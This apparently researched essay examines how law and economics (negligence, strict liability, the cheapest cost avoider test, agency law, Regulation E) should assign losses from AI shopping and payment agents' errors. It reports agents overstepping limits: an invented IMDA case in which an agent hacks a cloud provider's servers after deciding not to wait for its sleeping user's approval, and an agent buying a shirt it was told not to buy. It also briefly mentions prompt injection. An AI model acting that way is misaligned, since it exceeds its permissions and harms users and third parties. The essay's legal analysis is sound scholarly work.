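# Who should pay when an AI agent makes a costly mistake

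## Agent errors, the parties involved and how a loss is assigned

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone by planning and taking a series of actions. A growing number of agents can now spend money, and they sometimes buy things nobody wanted. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy one replacement part for under $200. The agent orders ten, the bill comes to $2,000 with shipping, and the seller refuses returns. The user needed only one part, so they lose about $1,800, less whatever they can get by reselling the other nine. The user's own agent placed the order on the user's own card, so there was no theft. The seller shipped what the agent ordered, and the bank paid a charge that looked like any other.

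That $1,800 loss could fall on the user, the company that built the agent, the company that trained the AI model inside it, the website that took the order, or the bank. The choice also affects future losses, because a party has more reason to prevent losses it expects to pay for. An *agent error* here is an action by an AI agent that causes a loss and that either goes against what its user wanted or wrongs someone else.

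### Consent given in advance

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper by a working group of lawyers, academics and company staff convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes the features most agents share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets. A large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) chooses each step, and ordinary software tools carry it out, for example by searching a website or filling in an order form. The model's choices may vary from one run to the next, even on the same instruction, which makes an agent harder to test than a conventional program.

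For payments, the important difference is when the customer agrees. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group of US retail banks, contrasts agent purchases with automatic bill payment. Someone who sets up autopay for the electricity bill on the 15th has fixed the payee and the date, and the software follows the rule. Someone who asks an agent for the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old has fixed a price limit and a purpose. The agent chooses the laptop, the seller, the delivery terms and the time of purchase, and may tell the customer only after it has paid. The association calls this authorization "prospective and conditional", meaning that the customer agrees beforehand to any purchase that meets certain conditions, and the agent judges whether a given purchase meets them.

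Not every product works this way yet. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment feature for the company's agents that requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. Steele adds that OpenAI aims to give the agents more control later. With this check, the ten-parts purchase would go through only if the user approved the $2,000 total without reading it.

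The requirement that users approve each purchase may be temporary. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that it will not and should not last, since an agent that needs approval each time is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". Once users approve the instruction instead of each purchase, their protection lies mostly in limits set beforehand. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* lists the limits that came with a partnership announced in June 2026: spending caps, restrictions on merchants, and thresholds above which the agent must ask for approval.

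### The parties in the chain

An ordinary agent purchase involves six parties.

| Party | What it supplies | In the ten-parts purchase |
|---|---|---|
| User | The task, the limits, and access to a card or account | Asked for one part under $200 |
| Deployer | The agent: a model combined with tools, standing instructions, safeguards and approval screens | Offered the shopping agent to the user |
| Model developer | The trained AI model that works out each step | Trained the model that chose the quantity |
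| Platform | The marketplace, website or app store where the agent acts or where the user obtained it | Accepted an order for ten |
| Payment firm | Card credentials, authorization of the charge, fraud monitoring | Passed a $2,000 charge |
| Merchant | The goods and the terms of sale | Shipped ten and refuses returns |

The user may be a business rather than a consumer. Fortune (2026) reported that Mastercard plans to let agents buy for businesses, so that a coffee shop could authorize one to purchase web and advertising services for a launch.

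Real chains are often longer. The Consumer Bankers Association lists eleven groups of participants, among them data aggregators, payment processors and the issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency). IMDA separates the firm that builds an agent from the firms that supply its tools and coordinate its steps. Each additional firm can blame another for a loss, and their records may not show who is responsible. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The retailer records an order from the user's account, the agent's provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. These records may all be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

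One company can hold several roles. OpenAI is both a model developer and a deployer because it trains the models and builds the agents that use its wallet, while American Express, Mastercard and Visa provide the payment services. Amazon is both a platform and a deployer because it runs a marketplace and offers an assistant that shops there. A rule aimed at deployers would apply to OpenAI for its own agents and to a three-person firm that builds an agent on a rented model and has almost no money.

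It also matters whom the agent acts for. A shopper's agent takes its task from the shopper, who chose it and can set its limits. An airline's customer-service agent takes its task from the airline, and the passenger who uses it chose neither the agent nor its limits and deals with it much as they would with a clerk at the counter. The airline is the deployer and the passenger is a member of the public, so it is harder to argue that the passenger accepted the risk. The two kinds of agent can also deal with each other, each acting for its own side.

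### Four kinds of error

In most agent errors, the agent misreads instructions, invents facts, exceeds its permissions or is manipulated by an outsider. These errors differ in who loses money first, before any law or contract shifts the loss to someone else.

The ten-parts purchase looks most like a misread instruction. The Consumer Bankers Association gives an everyday example, in which a customer asks for five apples and the agent buys five pounds, or about twenty. The instruction is often part of the problem. A customer who orders groceries may not mention the size of the freezer, and in January 2026 the association said agents had little ability to notice that such a detail was missing and ask for it. In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorized,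 and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

In cases like these, the user bears the loss first. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to a person the customer has handed a credit card, whose purchases the bank treats as authorized and whose wrong choices are the customer's problem. Kiplinger names American Express as the only card company that offers protection against an agent's incorrect purchases. According to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, some of the largest banks are already warning customers to be careful with these agents.

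Language models also state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. If a shopper's agent wrongly reports that a seller accepts returns, the user who relied on that bears the loss. If an airline's own agent promises a refund that the airline does not give, the passenger who bought a ticket because of the promise bears the loss first. The loss passes to the airline, as deployer, when the airline honours the promise or a court makes it do so.

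In the shirt order, an agent exceeded its permissions and caused a small loss. IMDA's working group built its discussion around a more serious invented case, in which a user called Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud company that hosts it is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the company's servers. The hack causes further downtime and makes other customers' documents public, and identity thieves exploit some of the leaked information. Alice had told the agent to ask before any high-impact action. In its recorded reasoning, the agent acknowledged this instruction but noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up. The first losses fall on third parties, some of whom have never dealt with Alice or the company that supplied her agent.

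Whether an agent misread an instruction or exceeded a limit depends on where the limit was set. If the user of the shopping agent only typed "under $200", the agent may have taken that as the price of each part. If the user had put a $200 cap on the card credential and the charge still went through, a control failed, and the firm that ran that control bears more responsibility.

Sometimes nobody has set a limit. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a financial company that gave an agent access to its billing databases to reconcile its ledger. A corrupted entry sent the agent into a loop, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, at a cost of about $50,000. The company was both user and deployer, so it was responsible for the bill. The account is second-hand, from a report by Google Cloud and its security arm Mandiant,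 but the mechanism is simple enough to be plausible.

An outsider can also turn an agent against its user, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The Consumer Bankers Association gives a simpler example, in which an agent shopping for new Nikes pays $10,000 for a counterfeit pair. The money comes out of the user's account first in these cases too. But they resemble ordinary card fraud more than the other kinds do, so the payment firm may have to refund the money if the law treats the payment as unauthorized. Wagman's holiday example includes a less clear case, in which the airline's agent makes a counteroffer that drops the checked bags without saying so, and the family's agent accepts. This could be seen as either manipulation or hard bargaining.

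### How the law moves a loss

A loss stays with whoever suffers it first unless a rule or contract shifts it. The most common ground for shifting it is *negligence*, under which a party must pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. According to IMDA, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused a loss which was not too remote. In the example of the ten parts, the user might argue that any sensible deployer would make its agent stop when an order comes to ten times the stated budget. Proving this could easily cost more than $1,800, since the evidence is in the deployer's systems. Members of the working group worried about this expense. They also worried that if every company took reasonable care and the agent still did something nobody expected, the victim would have no one to claim from in negligence.

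*Strict liability* is a duty to pay whether or not one was careless. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbouring mine. The case established that the landowner is liable for such an escape even without negligence. Product liability applies a related idea to the makers and sellers of defective goods, though the injured person must still show a defect. Some of IMDA's members found the escaping water a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were wary of grouping agents with dangerous things. If deployers were strictly liable for agent errors, the user with ten parts would need to show what they had asked for and what the agent did, but not that the deployer had been careless.

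Companies can also shift losses among themselves with an *indemnity*, a contract term by which one party agrees to cover another's losses. For example, a deployer might promise to reimburse a bank for refunds the bank pays customers on agent purchases. But deals between businesses and their suppliers do not bind consumers or regulators, according to Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

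A *liability cap* is a legal limit on how much of a loss one party can be made to bear, with the rest falling on others. US law limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized debit to $50 if they report it within two days of discovering it, but whether that protection covers a purchase by the consumer's own agent is unsettled. A cap can also protect a company. IMDA's group considered a numerical limit on what firms would owe under strict liability.

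None of these devices can make the agent itself pay. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which relays an analysis by the firm Gamma Law, explains that under US law an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or take on obligations, and a court cannot impose damages on it. Without money of its own, it cannot compensate a victim or suffer a financial loss. The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is a person or firm that agrees to act for another and owes that other loyalty and care. Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to software. Competition Policy International reports that under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that built, altered or used an AI system cannot plead that the system did the damage on its own.

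The bill therefore goes to a person or a company. Wagman suggests choosing between them by asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, a test that economists of law have long applied to accidents. There are five main answers to the question of who should pay:

- The user should pay, because the user chose to delegate, wrote the instruction and set the limits.
- The payment firm should pay everything above a small fixed sum, because it can screen charges and spread the losses over millions of customers.
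- The deployer or the platform should pay, because one designs the agent and the other controls the place where it acts.
- The model developer should pay, because many errors begin in the model, and a repair there reaches every agent built on it.
- The law should name no payer, and should leave the parties to divide the losses through contracts, network rules and insurance.

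## The cheapest cost avoider test

The test that Wagman suggests comes from Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor whose book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) helped to found the economic study of law. Economists who studied accidents before the 1960s mostly asked how best to compensate the victims. According to Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that liability also changes what people do before an accident happens. Calabresi took it as given that accident law exists mainly to reduce "the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding accidents". Some losses are therefore not worth preventing, because a check that costs $3 for every $2 it saves increases that sum.

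Calabresi divided the costs into three kinds:

- *Primary costs* are the losses themselves, plus whatever people spend on preventing them.
- *Secondary costs* come from concentrating a loss on one victim. Losing $1,800 can leave a household short of rent, while a bank can recover the same sum through a tiny increase in its fees.
- *Tertiary costs* are the expense of running the system, such as lawyers, investigators and courts.

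Tertiary costs matter a lot for agent errors because many of the losses are small. A rule that prevents a few more bad purchases may still be a poor rule if every $1,800 claim needs an expert to read the agent's logs. Posner, a federal judge and long-standing critic of the book, disputes the idea of secondary costs. He argues that an insurance payout transfers money without using up resources, so the only real cost of leaving victims to buy their own insurance is the insurer's overhead.

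The cheapest cost avoider test deals with primary costs. Calabresi defined it through a thought experiment, which *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) repeats. The whole loss falls on a party chosen at random, and the cheapest cost avoider is the person whom that party would find it most worthwhile to "bribe" to behave differently.

### Who is best placed to decide

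Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff, then a law professor at Indiana, turned this definition into a question for courts. Under their test, a court decides which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party bears the loss, careless or not, and decides for itself, instead of the court, whether a precaution is worth taking. If one party knows most about the costs but another is best able to act, the court has to weigh one advantage against the other.

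Their example of a drug shows why knowledge alone is not enough. Suppose the drug causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A clear warning gives users the odds, but they cannot tell whether they will be the one harmed, and if no other treatment exists, they cannot act on the information. The manufacturer can compare the cost of the lost legs with the cost of research into a safer drug or a test that identifies the people at risk. The manufacturer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, even if no safer drug exists yet. If the product were a cosmetic with many substitutes, and an accurate test came in the box, the user might be the cheapest cost avoider instead.

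A notice that agents make mistakes doesn't help users avoid them, because users still don't know which orders will go wrong. They can, however, cap their losses by using a card with a $200 limit.

Calabresi and Hirschoff also argue that an employer may be the right party to charge even when a worker was careless, because the employer knows that workers are sometimes careless and can buy a machine that is hard to misuse. The same reasoning applies to approval screens. Some users will carelessly approve a $2,000 total without reading it, but the deployer can see how often this happens and redesign the screen.

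Two refinements to the test matter for agents. First, the loss has to reach the party the court intends. Leaving a loss with users because they are best placed to avoid it achieves little if a card guarantee then repays them. Second, some victims are outsiders, like the customers whose documents became public when Alice's agent hacked a cloud company. If both the maker and the user of a product were better placed than the outsider to avoid the loss, Calabresi and Hirschoff would generally let the outsider recover from either one, and whichever paid could claim the money back from the cheapest cost avoider. They make an exception where it is clear which of the two was better placed and a second claim would be very expensive. In that case, an outsider who sued the wrong party would recover nothing from it, which gives outsiders a reason to sue the right one.

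### The Hand formula

In negligence cases, the court makes the comparison itself. The usual formula comes from the American appeals judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). He had to decide who should pay for a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug had adjusted the barge's mooring lines, which then gave way. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

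Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty depends on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L.

If an agent makes a $2,000 mistake once in 10,000 orders, P × L is 20 cents an order, so a precaution that always prevents the mistake is required if it costs less than that.

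Hand found that the barge's owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours, and he divided the loss according to what each party could have prevented. An attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, so the owner recovered all of the collision damage. An attendant could have stopped it from sinking, so the owner bore a third of that damage, and the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug bore a third each. The loss from an agent's error can be divided in the same way. Suppose the user in the ten-parts purchase gets an email confirming the order and has a day to cancel it. The deployer may be the cheapest avoider of the mistaken order, but once the email arrives, the user can avoid the loss with almost no effort.

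Calabresi and Hirschoff argue that courts will usually find their test easier to apply than the Hand formula. To apply the Hand formula properly, a judge has to work out what the precaution would have cost and what it would have saved. Under their test, the judge only has to decide which party was better placed to know both amounts.

They also show that fault rules can lead the wrong party to take precautions. Suppose an injurer can prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim can prevent it for $50. Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, a careless victim recovers nothing, so the injurer can skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim must either spend the $50 or lose the claim. The victim spends the $50 to avoid the $100 loss, and preventing the accident costs $45 more than it should.

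### How carefully and how often

The Hand formula covers how carefully people act, but losses also depend on how often they act. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) models how the two liability rules affect both. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care never has to pay, although some accidents still happen. The driver has no reason to consider those accidents when deciding whether to make a trip, and so drives too much. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident, and so drives carefully and only when the trip is worth more than the harm it is expected to cause.

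When the injurer is a business, negligence liability can also encourage too much activity through prices. Careful taxi drivers who are liable only for negligence can leave the cost of the remaining accidents out of their fares, so passengers take too many rides. Similarly, a deployer that owes only reasonable care can leave the cost of the remaining errors out of its price. The agent then looks cheaper than it is, and people hand it too many tasks.

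Most people who use a shopping agent are customers of its deployer, and Shavell's results for customers depend on what they know about the risk. In his example of food poisoning, if diners know how risky each restaurant is, the liability rule does not matter, because they will avoid the dirty ones. If they know only the average risk and restaurants are not liable, a restaurant gains nothing from a cleaner kitchen, because diners cannot tell it from the others and will not pay more to eat there. Under strict liability, the price of the meal includes the losses, so the result is right even when diners misjudge the risk.

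Few users could compare the error rates of two shopping agents, so the closest match is probably the case in which diners know only the average risk. Shavell makes an exception for harms that money cannot compensate for, such as death, but this matters less here because most agent errors cost money. More importantly, the restaurant results rest on the assumption that only the seller can take care, whereas users of agents can take some too, by writing clearer instructions and setting limits.

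In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) later criticized the law's practice of reserving strict liability for unusual activities. If courts continue this practice, AI agents may fall outside strict liability simply because so many people use them.

### A million tasks

An invented example shows how the test works with numbers. One deployer's agent does a million tasks a year. In 100 of them it makes an error that costs $2,000, so the total loss is $200,000. Four parties could each do something about it:

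| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Loss prevented | Loss remaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Users check every order | $300,000 | $160,000 (80%) | $40,000 | $340,000 |
| Deployer adds a confirmation step | $40,000 | $140,000 (70%) | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Payment firm holds odd orders | $60,000 | $80,000 (40%) | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Model developer retrains the model | $150,000 | $100,000 (50%) | $100,000 | $250,000 |

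The last column is the sum that Calabresi wanted to minimize, and it is lowest with the deployer's confirmation step. Checking by users prevents the most errors but is the worst choice because it costs 30 cents an order. The average loss is only 20 cents an order, so even a perfect check would cost more than it saved. The deployer's step costs 4 cents an order, a figure that has to include the time users spend answering the prompts.

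Calabresi's thought experiment leads to the same answer. If the law put the whole $200,000 loss on the payment firm, the firm would do best to pay the deployer to add the step. That would prevent $140,000 in losses for a little over $40,000, while the firm's own precaution would prevent $80,000 for $60,000. Whether firms really make such deals is discussed under the case for contracts.

Once the deployer has acted, it is not worth having the payment firm hold odd orders as well. The deployer's step leaves $60,000 of losses. If each precaution stops the same share of errors whether or not another is already in place, holding odd orders would cost $60,000 and prevent only $24,000 of those losses. The total cost would be $136,000 instead of $100,000. A court that applied the Hand formula to each party separately could miss this, because the firm's precaution saves more than it costs when considered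 alone, which makes the firm look negligent for leaving it out.

Retraining is not worthwhile at this scale either, since it would cost $150,000 and prevent $30,000 of losses. But the developer only has to retrain the model once, however many deployers use it. Suppose 20 deployers of the same size share the model, and all of them add the confirmation step. Together they spend $800,000 on it, and $1.2 million of losses remain. Retraining would halve those losses, saving $600,000 for $150,000, and the total would fall from $2 million to $1.55 million. With more than five such deployers, retraining is worth its cost.

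The confirmation steps are still worth their cost after retraining, because each one costs $40,000 and prevents $70,000 in losses. The best answer is therefore both the deployers and the developer.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the payment firm's costs grow with the number of orders, because staff must review each order they hold. If the firm could build a filter once for $60,000 and run it on all 20 deployers' orders at no further cost, the filter would also save money, even after the other two precautions. The second is that retraining removes errors that the confirmation step misses. If the two mostly catch the same errors, retraining saves less, although it only has to prevent an eighth of the remaining $1.2 million to cover its cost. The real figures have to come from evidence about what each party can do to prevent agent errors.

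### Kolt's version for AI agents

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposes a similar criterion for agents in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). The paper starts from the "many hands problem", in which several firms and people design, deploy and use an agent, and each may bear some responsibility for the harm. Allocating losses by blame could leave none of them liable, because each could blame the agent's autonomy. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that operators might avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

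Kolt would instead consider each party's ability to prevent harm beforehand and its resources to remedy harm afterwards. A court or legislature could assess this by asking three things:

- What does the party know about the agent, for example from safety tests?
- Can it change how the agent is designed or how it operates?
- Does it have the technical staff and the money to prevent harm or to pay for it?

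The first half of the criterion is close to Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, but the party most able to prevent a loss may not be the one who can do so at the lowest cost. In the million-task example, users are the most able to prevent losses, but the cost of doing so would be too high to justify. Kolt probably would not want to make users pay for losses on that ground. In the published version of the article, Kolt (2026) argues that relying too heavily on human oversight is impractical and defeats the purpose of having an agent.

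The second half covers whether the party can pay, which the million-task example leaves out. Suppose the deployer is a three-person firm with $50,000 and is liable for every error. If it does nothing, it owes $200,000 and goes bankrupt. If it spends $40,000 on the confirmation step, it owes $60,000 and still goes bankrupt, so liability gives it no reason to add the step. Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* when it has too little money to pay the damages it could owe, and such a firm has too little reason to prevent them.

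The party that can best afford a loss may not be the one that can best prevent it, and Kolt does not say how to weigh the two. A payment firm can easily afford the loss but may be poor at preventing it, while a small deployer may be good at preventing the loss but struggle to afford it. Charging the richest party can also change who builds agents. Kolt raises this worry about a stricter standard of care for specialized agents, which might lead companies such as OpenAI and Google to leave those agents to smaller firms that make less safe ones.

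### Objections and replies

Courts will rarely have figures like those in the table. The firms hold the data, and each has a reason to exaggerate the cost of its own precautions. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that Hand doubted anyone could put numbers on the formula. They say their test needs only a ranking, which a court can often get from simpler questions, such as who knew more about the risk and who had alternatives.

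In the example, the ranking holds even if the estimates are far off. The deployer's step would have to cost three times as much, $120,000, before the payment firm's precaution was equally good. A court would find it harder to judge whether retraining is worthwhile, because that depends on how many deployers share the model. The developer knows that number, which is a reason to let it make the calculation.

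A ranking can still be wrong if nobody checks it against evidence, and Posner accuses Calabresi of not checking. Calabresi wrote that the move from fault-based claims to workers' compensation made an "enormous" difference to workplace accidents, but cited no data. Posner cites later research that leaves it unclear whether the change had any systematic effect, and says that injuries may even have risen because workers took less care. He also cites studies in which negligence liability, which Calabresi called "absurd", does reduce accidents. This criticism seems right, and it applies to AI agents too. The claim that deployers are the cheapest cost avoiders because they design the product is a guess until someone measures what their precautions prevent.

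Another objection is that the test's answer changes with technology. As long as a wallet shows users the total and makes them approve each purchase, they can catch a mistaken order for ten parts in a few seconds. Once agents buy without asking, users lose that chance, and someone else is probably the cheapest cost avoider. The economist Mario Rizzo goes further in a 1980 article, which *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarizes, arguing that uncertainty and technological change make efficiency an impossible goal for accident law. Rizzo still favours strict liability over negligence.

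Calabresi and Hirschoff's drug example partly answers this objection. The manufacturer pays because it is best placed to look for a safer drug, so the test already covers precautions that do not exist yet. For agents, this means asking who could find a cheaper precaution as well as who has one now. But if only deployers are liable, a developer with a promising idea for a safer model has less reason to pursue it, and nobody may ever learn that the developer was the cheapest cost avoider.

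Several parties may also need to take care at once. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives in every respect. The injurer and the victim would each have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of activity, and they cannot both do so. Splitting the loss weakens each side's incentive. In the example with 20 deployers, suppose each deployer splits its losses equally with the developer. Once the developer has retrained the model, the confirmation step would save a deployer only $35,000, which is less than the step costs.

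The problem is less serious than it sounds, because a negligence rule can still make both sides careful. In Shavell's model, injurers take due care to escape liability, and victims take care because they bear the remaining losses. The rule fails only to control how often injurers act. A court could apply the same rule to two companies by holding the developer to a standard of reasonable care and leaving the remaining losses with the deployer. But the court would then have to decide what counts as reasonable care in training a model, which again requires the figures used in the Hand formula.

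The last objection is that the cheapest cost avoider may not be the party that ought to pay. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, would instead compare the risks the two sides impose on each other. A passenger who asks an airline's agent about refunds doesn't expose the airline to a comparable risk, so on this view the airline should pay for a false answer even if the passenger could have checked the policy more easily. Calabresi and Hirschoff reply that Fletcher's principle often leads to the same results as their test, and that they prefer their results where the two differ. They accept, though, that fairness matters. A legislature may have good reason to choose a liability rule because it spreads losses or helps the poor.

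Fairness matters most when preventing an error would cost more than the error itself. In the example with one deployer, 30 users a year still lose $2,000 each after the confirmation step, and no further precaution is worth its cost. Under the Hand formula, those users bear the loss because nobody was negligent. Calabresi and Hirschoff describe a reversed rule, in which the injurer pays unless the victim could have avoided the accident for less than the accident cost. In their simplified model, both rules prevent the same number of accidents, so the choice between them is mainly about who should bear the remaining losses. If the deployer pays the $60,000 a year and adds it to its price, each task costs 6 cents more.

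## The case for leaving the loss with the user

The simplest rule is to leave the loss with whoever first bears it, which for most agent errors is the user. Several large US banks adopted this rule for customers' AI agents in 2026, and the older law on human agents mostly supports it.

The user picked the agent, wrote the instruction and decided how much money the agent could access, and the user gains when it works well. Only the user knows what they wanted. A bank can't tell whether an order for ten parts at $2,000 comes from a household that needed one or a repair shop that needed ten. In Calabresi and Hirschoff's terms, the user is well placed to weigh the risk of an error against the value of the task, because that value depends on facts nobody else has.

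This private knowledge also makes refund claims hard to check. If users could get their money back by reporting that the agent misunderstood them, some would say this about purchases they merely regretted. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, warns merchants that a customer who dislikes what the agent chose has an incentive to present the complaint as a failed delivery.

Free cover could also encourage reckless delegation. Suppose an agent saves a user $1 of effort on a task, but the instruction is so vague that the expected loss is $3. A user who bears the loss does the task by hand, while a user with free cover delegates it and gains $1 while someone else loses $3. Other customers then share the cost. If a bank has a million customers, and 50,000 of them use agents carelessly and lose an average of $100 each a year, refunds cost $5 million a year, or $5 per customer,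 and most of those customers have never used an agent. The evidence on whether refunds make people this careless comes from older payment methods, and a later section covers it.

Charging the deployer would also discourage excessive use, because the deployer would raise prices, as in Shavell's model. But if everyone pays the same price, careful users help cover the losses of careless ones, which does not happen when users bear their own losses.

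### How an agent binds the user

The law of agency has dealt with similar losses for centuries. An agent's acts bind the *principal*, the person who appointed the agent, if the agent has *actual authority*, which means the agent reasonably believes, based on the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants it to act that way. They also bind the principal if the agent has *apparent authority*, which means an outsider reasonably believes, based on the principal's words or conduct, that the agent may act that way.

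Suppose a firm's assistant has bought from the same supplier for years, and the firm privately tells the assistant to spend no more than $200. If the assistant orders $2,000 of goods, the supplier can usually hold the firm to the order. The supplier could not have known about the limit, while the firm chose the assistant and could have told the supplier. The rule therefore puts the loss on the party that could have prevented it more easily.

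Software fits this law awkwardly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not an agent. The result for the user is usually the same. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets two programs make a binding contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed its terms. The drafters' comments describe such a program as a tool and treat whoever uses a tool as generally responsible for what it does.

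Section 10 of the same act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make while dealing with another party's software, such as typing 10 instead of 1 on a seller's website. The buyer can get out of the order if the website gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must also tell the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms.

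The section probably wouldn't help the user with ten parts, because it refers to errors made by an individual, and here the user's own software made the mistake. Even if a court treated the software's mistake as the user's, most online shops let buyers review and correct an order before paying. The user would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely cancels a sale when only one side was wrong and the other had no reason to suspect it.

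The comparison with human agents also leaves out a protection for the principal. An assistant who disobeys instructions owes the firm compensation, so the firm can pay the supplier and then recover the money from the assistant. A user who is bound like a principal by an AI agent's actions has nobody to recover the money from unless they can claim against the deployer. Goodwin considers disputes between users and banks largely settled, and sees the real legal risk in disputes between users and the companies that provide the agents.

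### The delegated-access exception

For payments from US consumers' bank accounts, the main rules are the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. They work in four steps:

1. The payment must be an electronic transfer from a consumer's account, for example by debit card or through a payment app. Business accounts are outside the regulation, and credit cards have separate rules.
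2. Someone other than the consumer must have started the transfer without actual authority, and the consumer must have received no benefit from it. The transfer is then normally unauthorized, and the law caps the consumer's loss.
3. The cap disappears if the consumer had "furnished" that person with the card, code or other means of access. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer fully liable. A thief or fraudster who obtains the login does not trigger the exception.
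4. The exception ends when the consumer notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized. Any later transfer by that person counts as unauthorized, but the earlier ones stay with the consumer.

Suppose a user gives an agent their bank login and asks it to send $60 to a friend. On Monday it sends $600 to a stranger with the same name. The user tells the bank on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the agent sends another $600. If the exception applies to agents, the user bears Monday's loss, and the cap applies to Wednesday's. Telling the bank is therefore most useful against repeated errors, and only if they happen slowly enough for the user to react. The runaway billing agent that Churchill describes probably acted too fast for that.

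Banks and their lawyers mostly read the exception as covering AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association argues that a consumer who hands over payment credentials may be liable for transactions they did not intend, and Goodwin argues this more firmly. But the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may "unwittingly find themselves underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes, because Regulation E makes banks liable for several kinds of error.

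### Two cases about human agents

The Truth in Lending Act, which covers credit cards, also limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorized use. An issuer can more easily show that a credit card charge was authorized, because apparent authority is enough. Two decisions by the federal appeals court in New York show how judges have divided losses between cardholders and issuers when a human agent misused a card.

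In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), PHH issued Towers a card to buy fuel and services for a corporate jet. Towers let the jet's chief pilot use the card, and he put about $89,000 on it for charter flights. Towers argued that he had permission to use it only for flights carrying its own executives. The court held Towers liable for the full amount because fuel sellers had good reason to think that the jet's pilot could use the jet's card. The limit on liability protects a cardholder whose card is lost or stolen, but Towers handed its card over willingly. Towers could also choose who held the card and take it back, while the charges looked like ordinary fuel bills to the issuer.

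The result was more mixed in *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996). An assistant to Edward Minskoff, a New York property executive, obtained extra cards in her own name without permission. She charged more than $300,000 in under two years and hid it by handling the statements herself. The court held American Express responsible only for the charges made before the cardholder had a reasonable chance to examine the first statement. After that, the cardholder's failure to examine the statements gave the assistant apparent authority, because a cardholder is better placed than the issuer to tell whether charges are genuine.

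*Towers* is closer to the situation of a user who willingly gives an agent a card, and it favours the banks. The reasoning in *Minskoff* supports charging users for errors they could have noticed and stopped, such as a subscription that an agent renews every month. It gives less support for charging them for a single $2,000 order, because the money is gone before the statement arrives.

### What banks and brokers did in 2026

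Mills's *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios in October 2026, reported that major US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent their login, which most banks prohibit. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, though it told Axios it had seen no "rogue" ones.

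The problem was probably still small. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, received a daily count of blocked agents and told Reuters that there were "not many" (Barmann, 2026, *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*).

Other banks restricted agents partly because of liability. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America limited agents' access to deposits until it could establish who is liable for payments that an agent authorizes. This suggests the bank found the law less settled than Goodwin does. Albu also reports a commercial motive. Lenders told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

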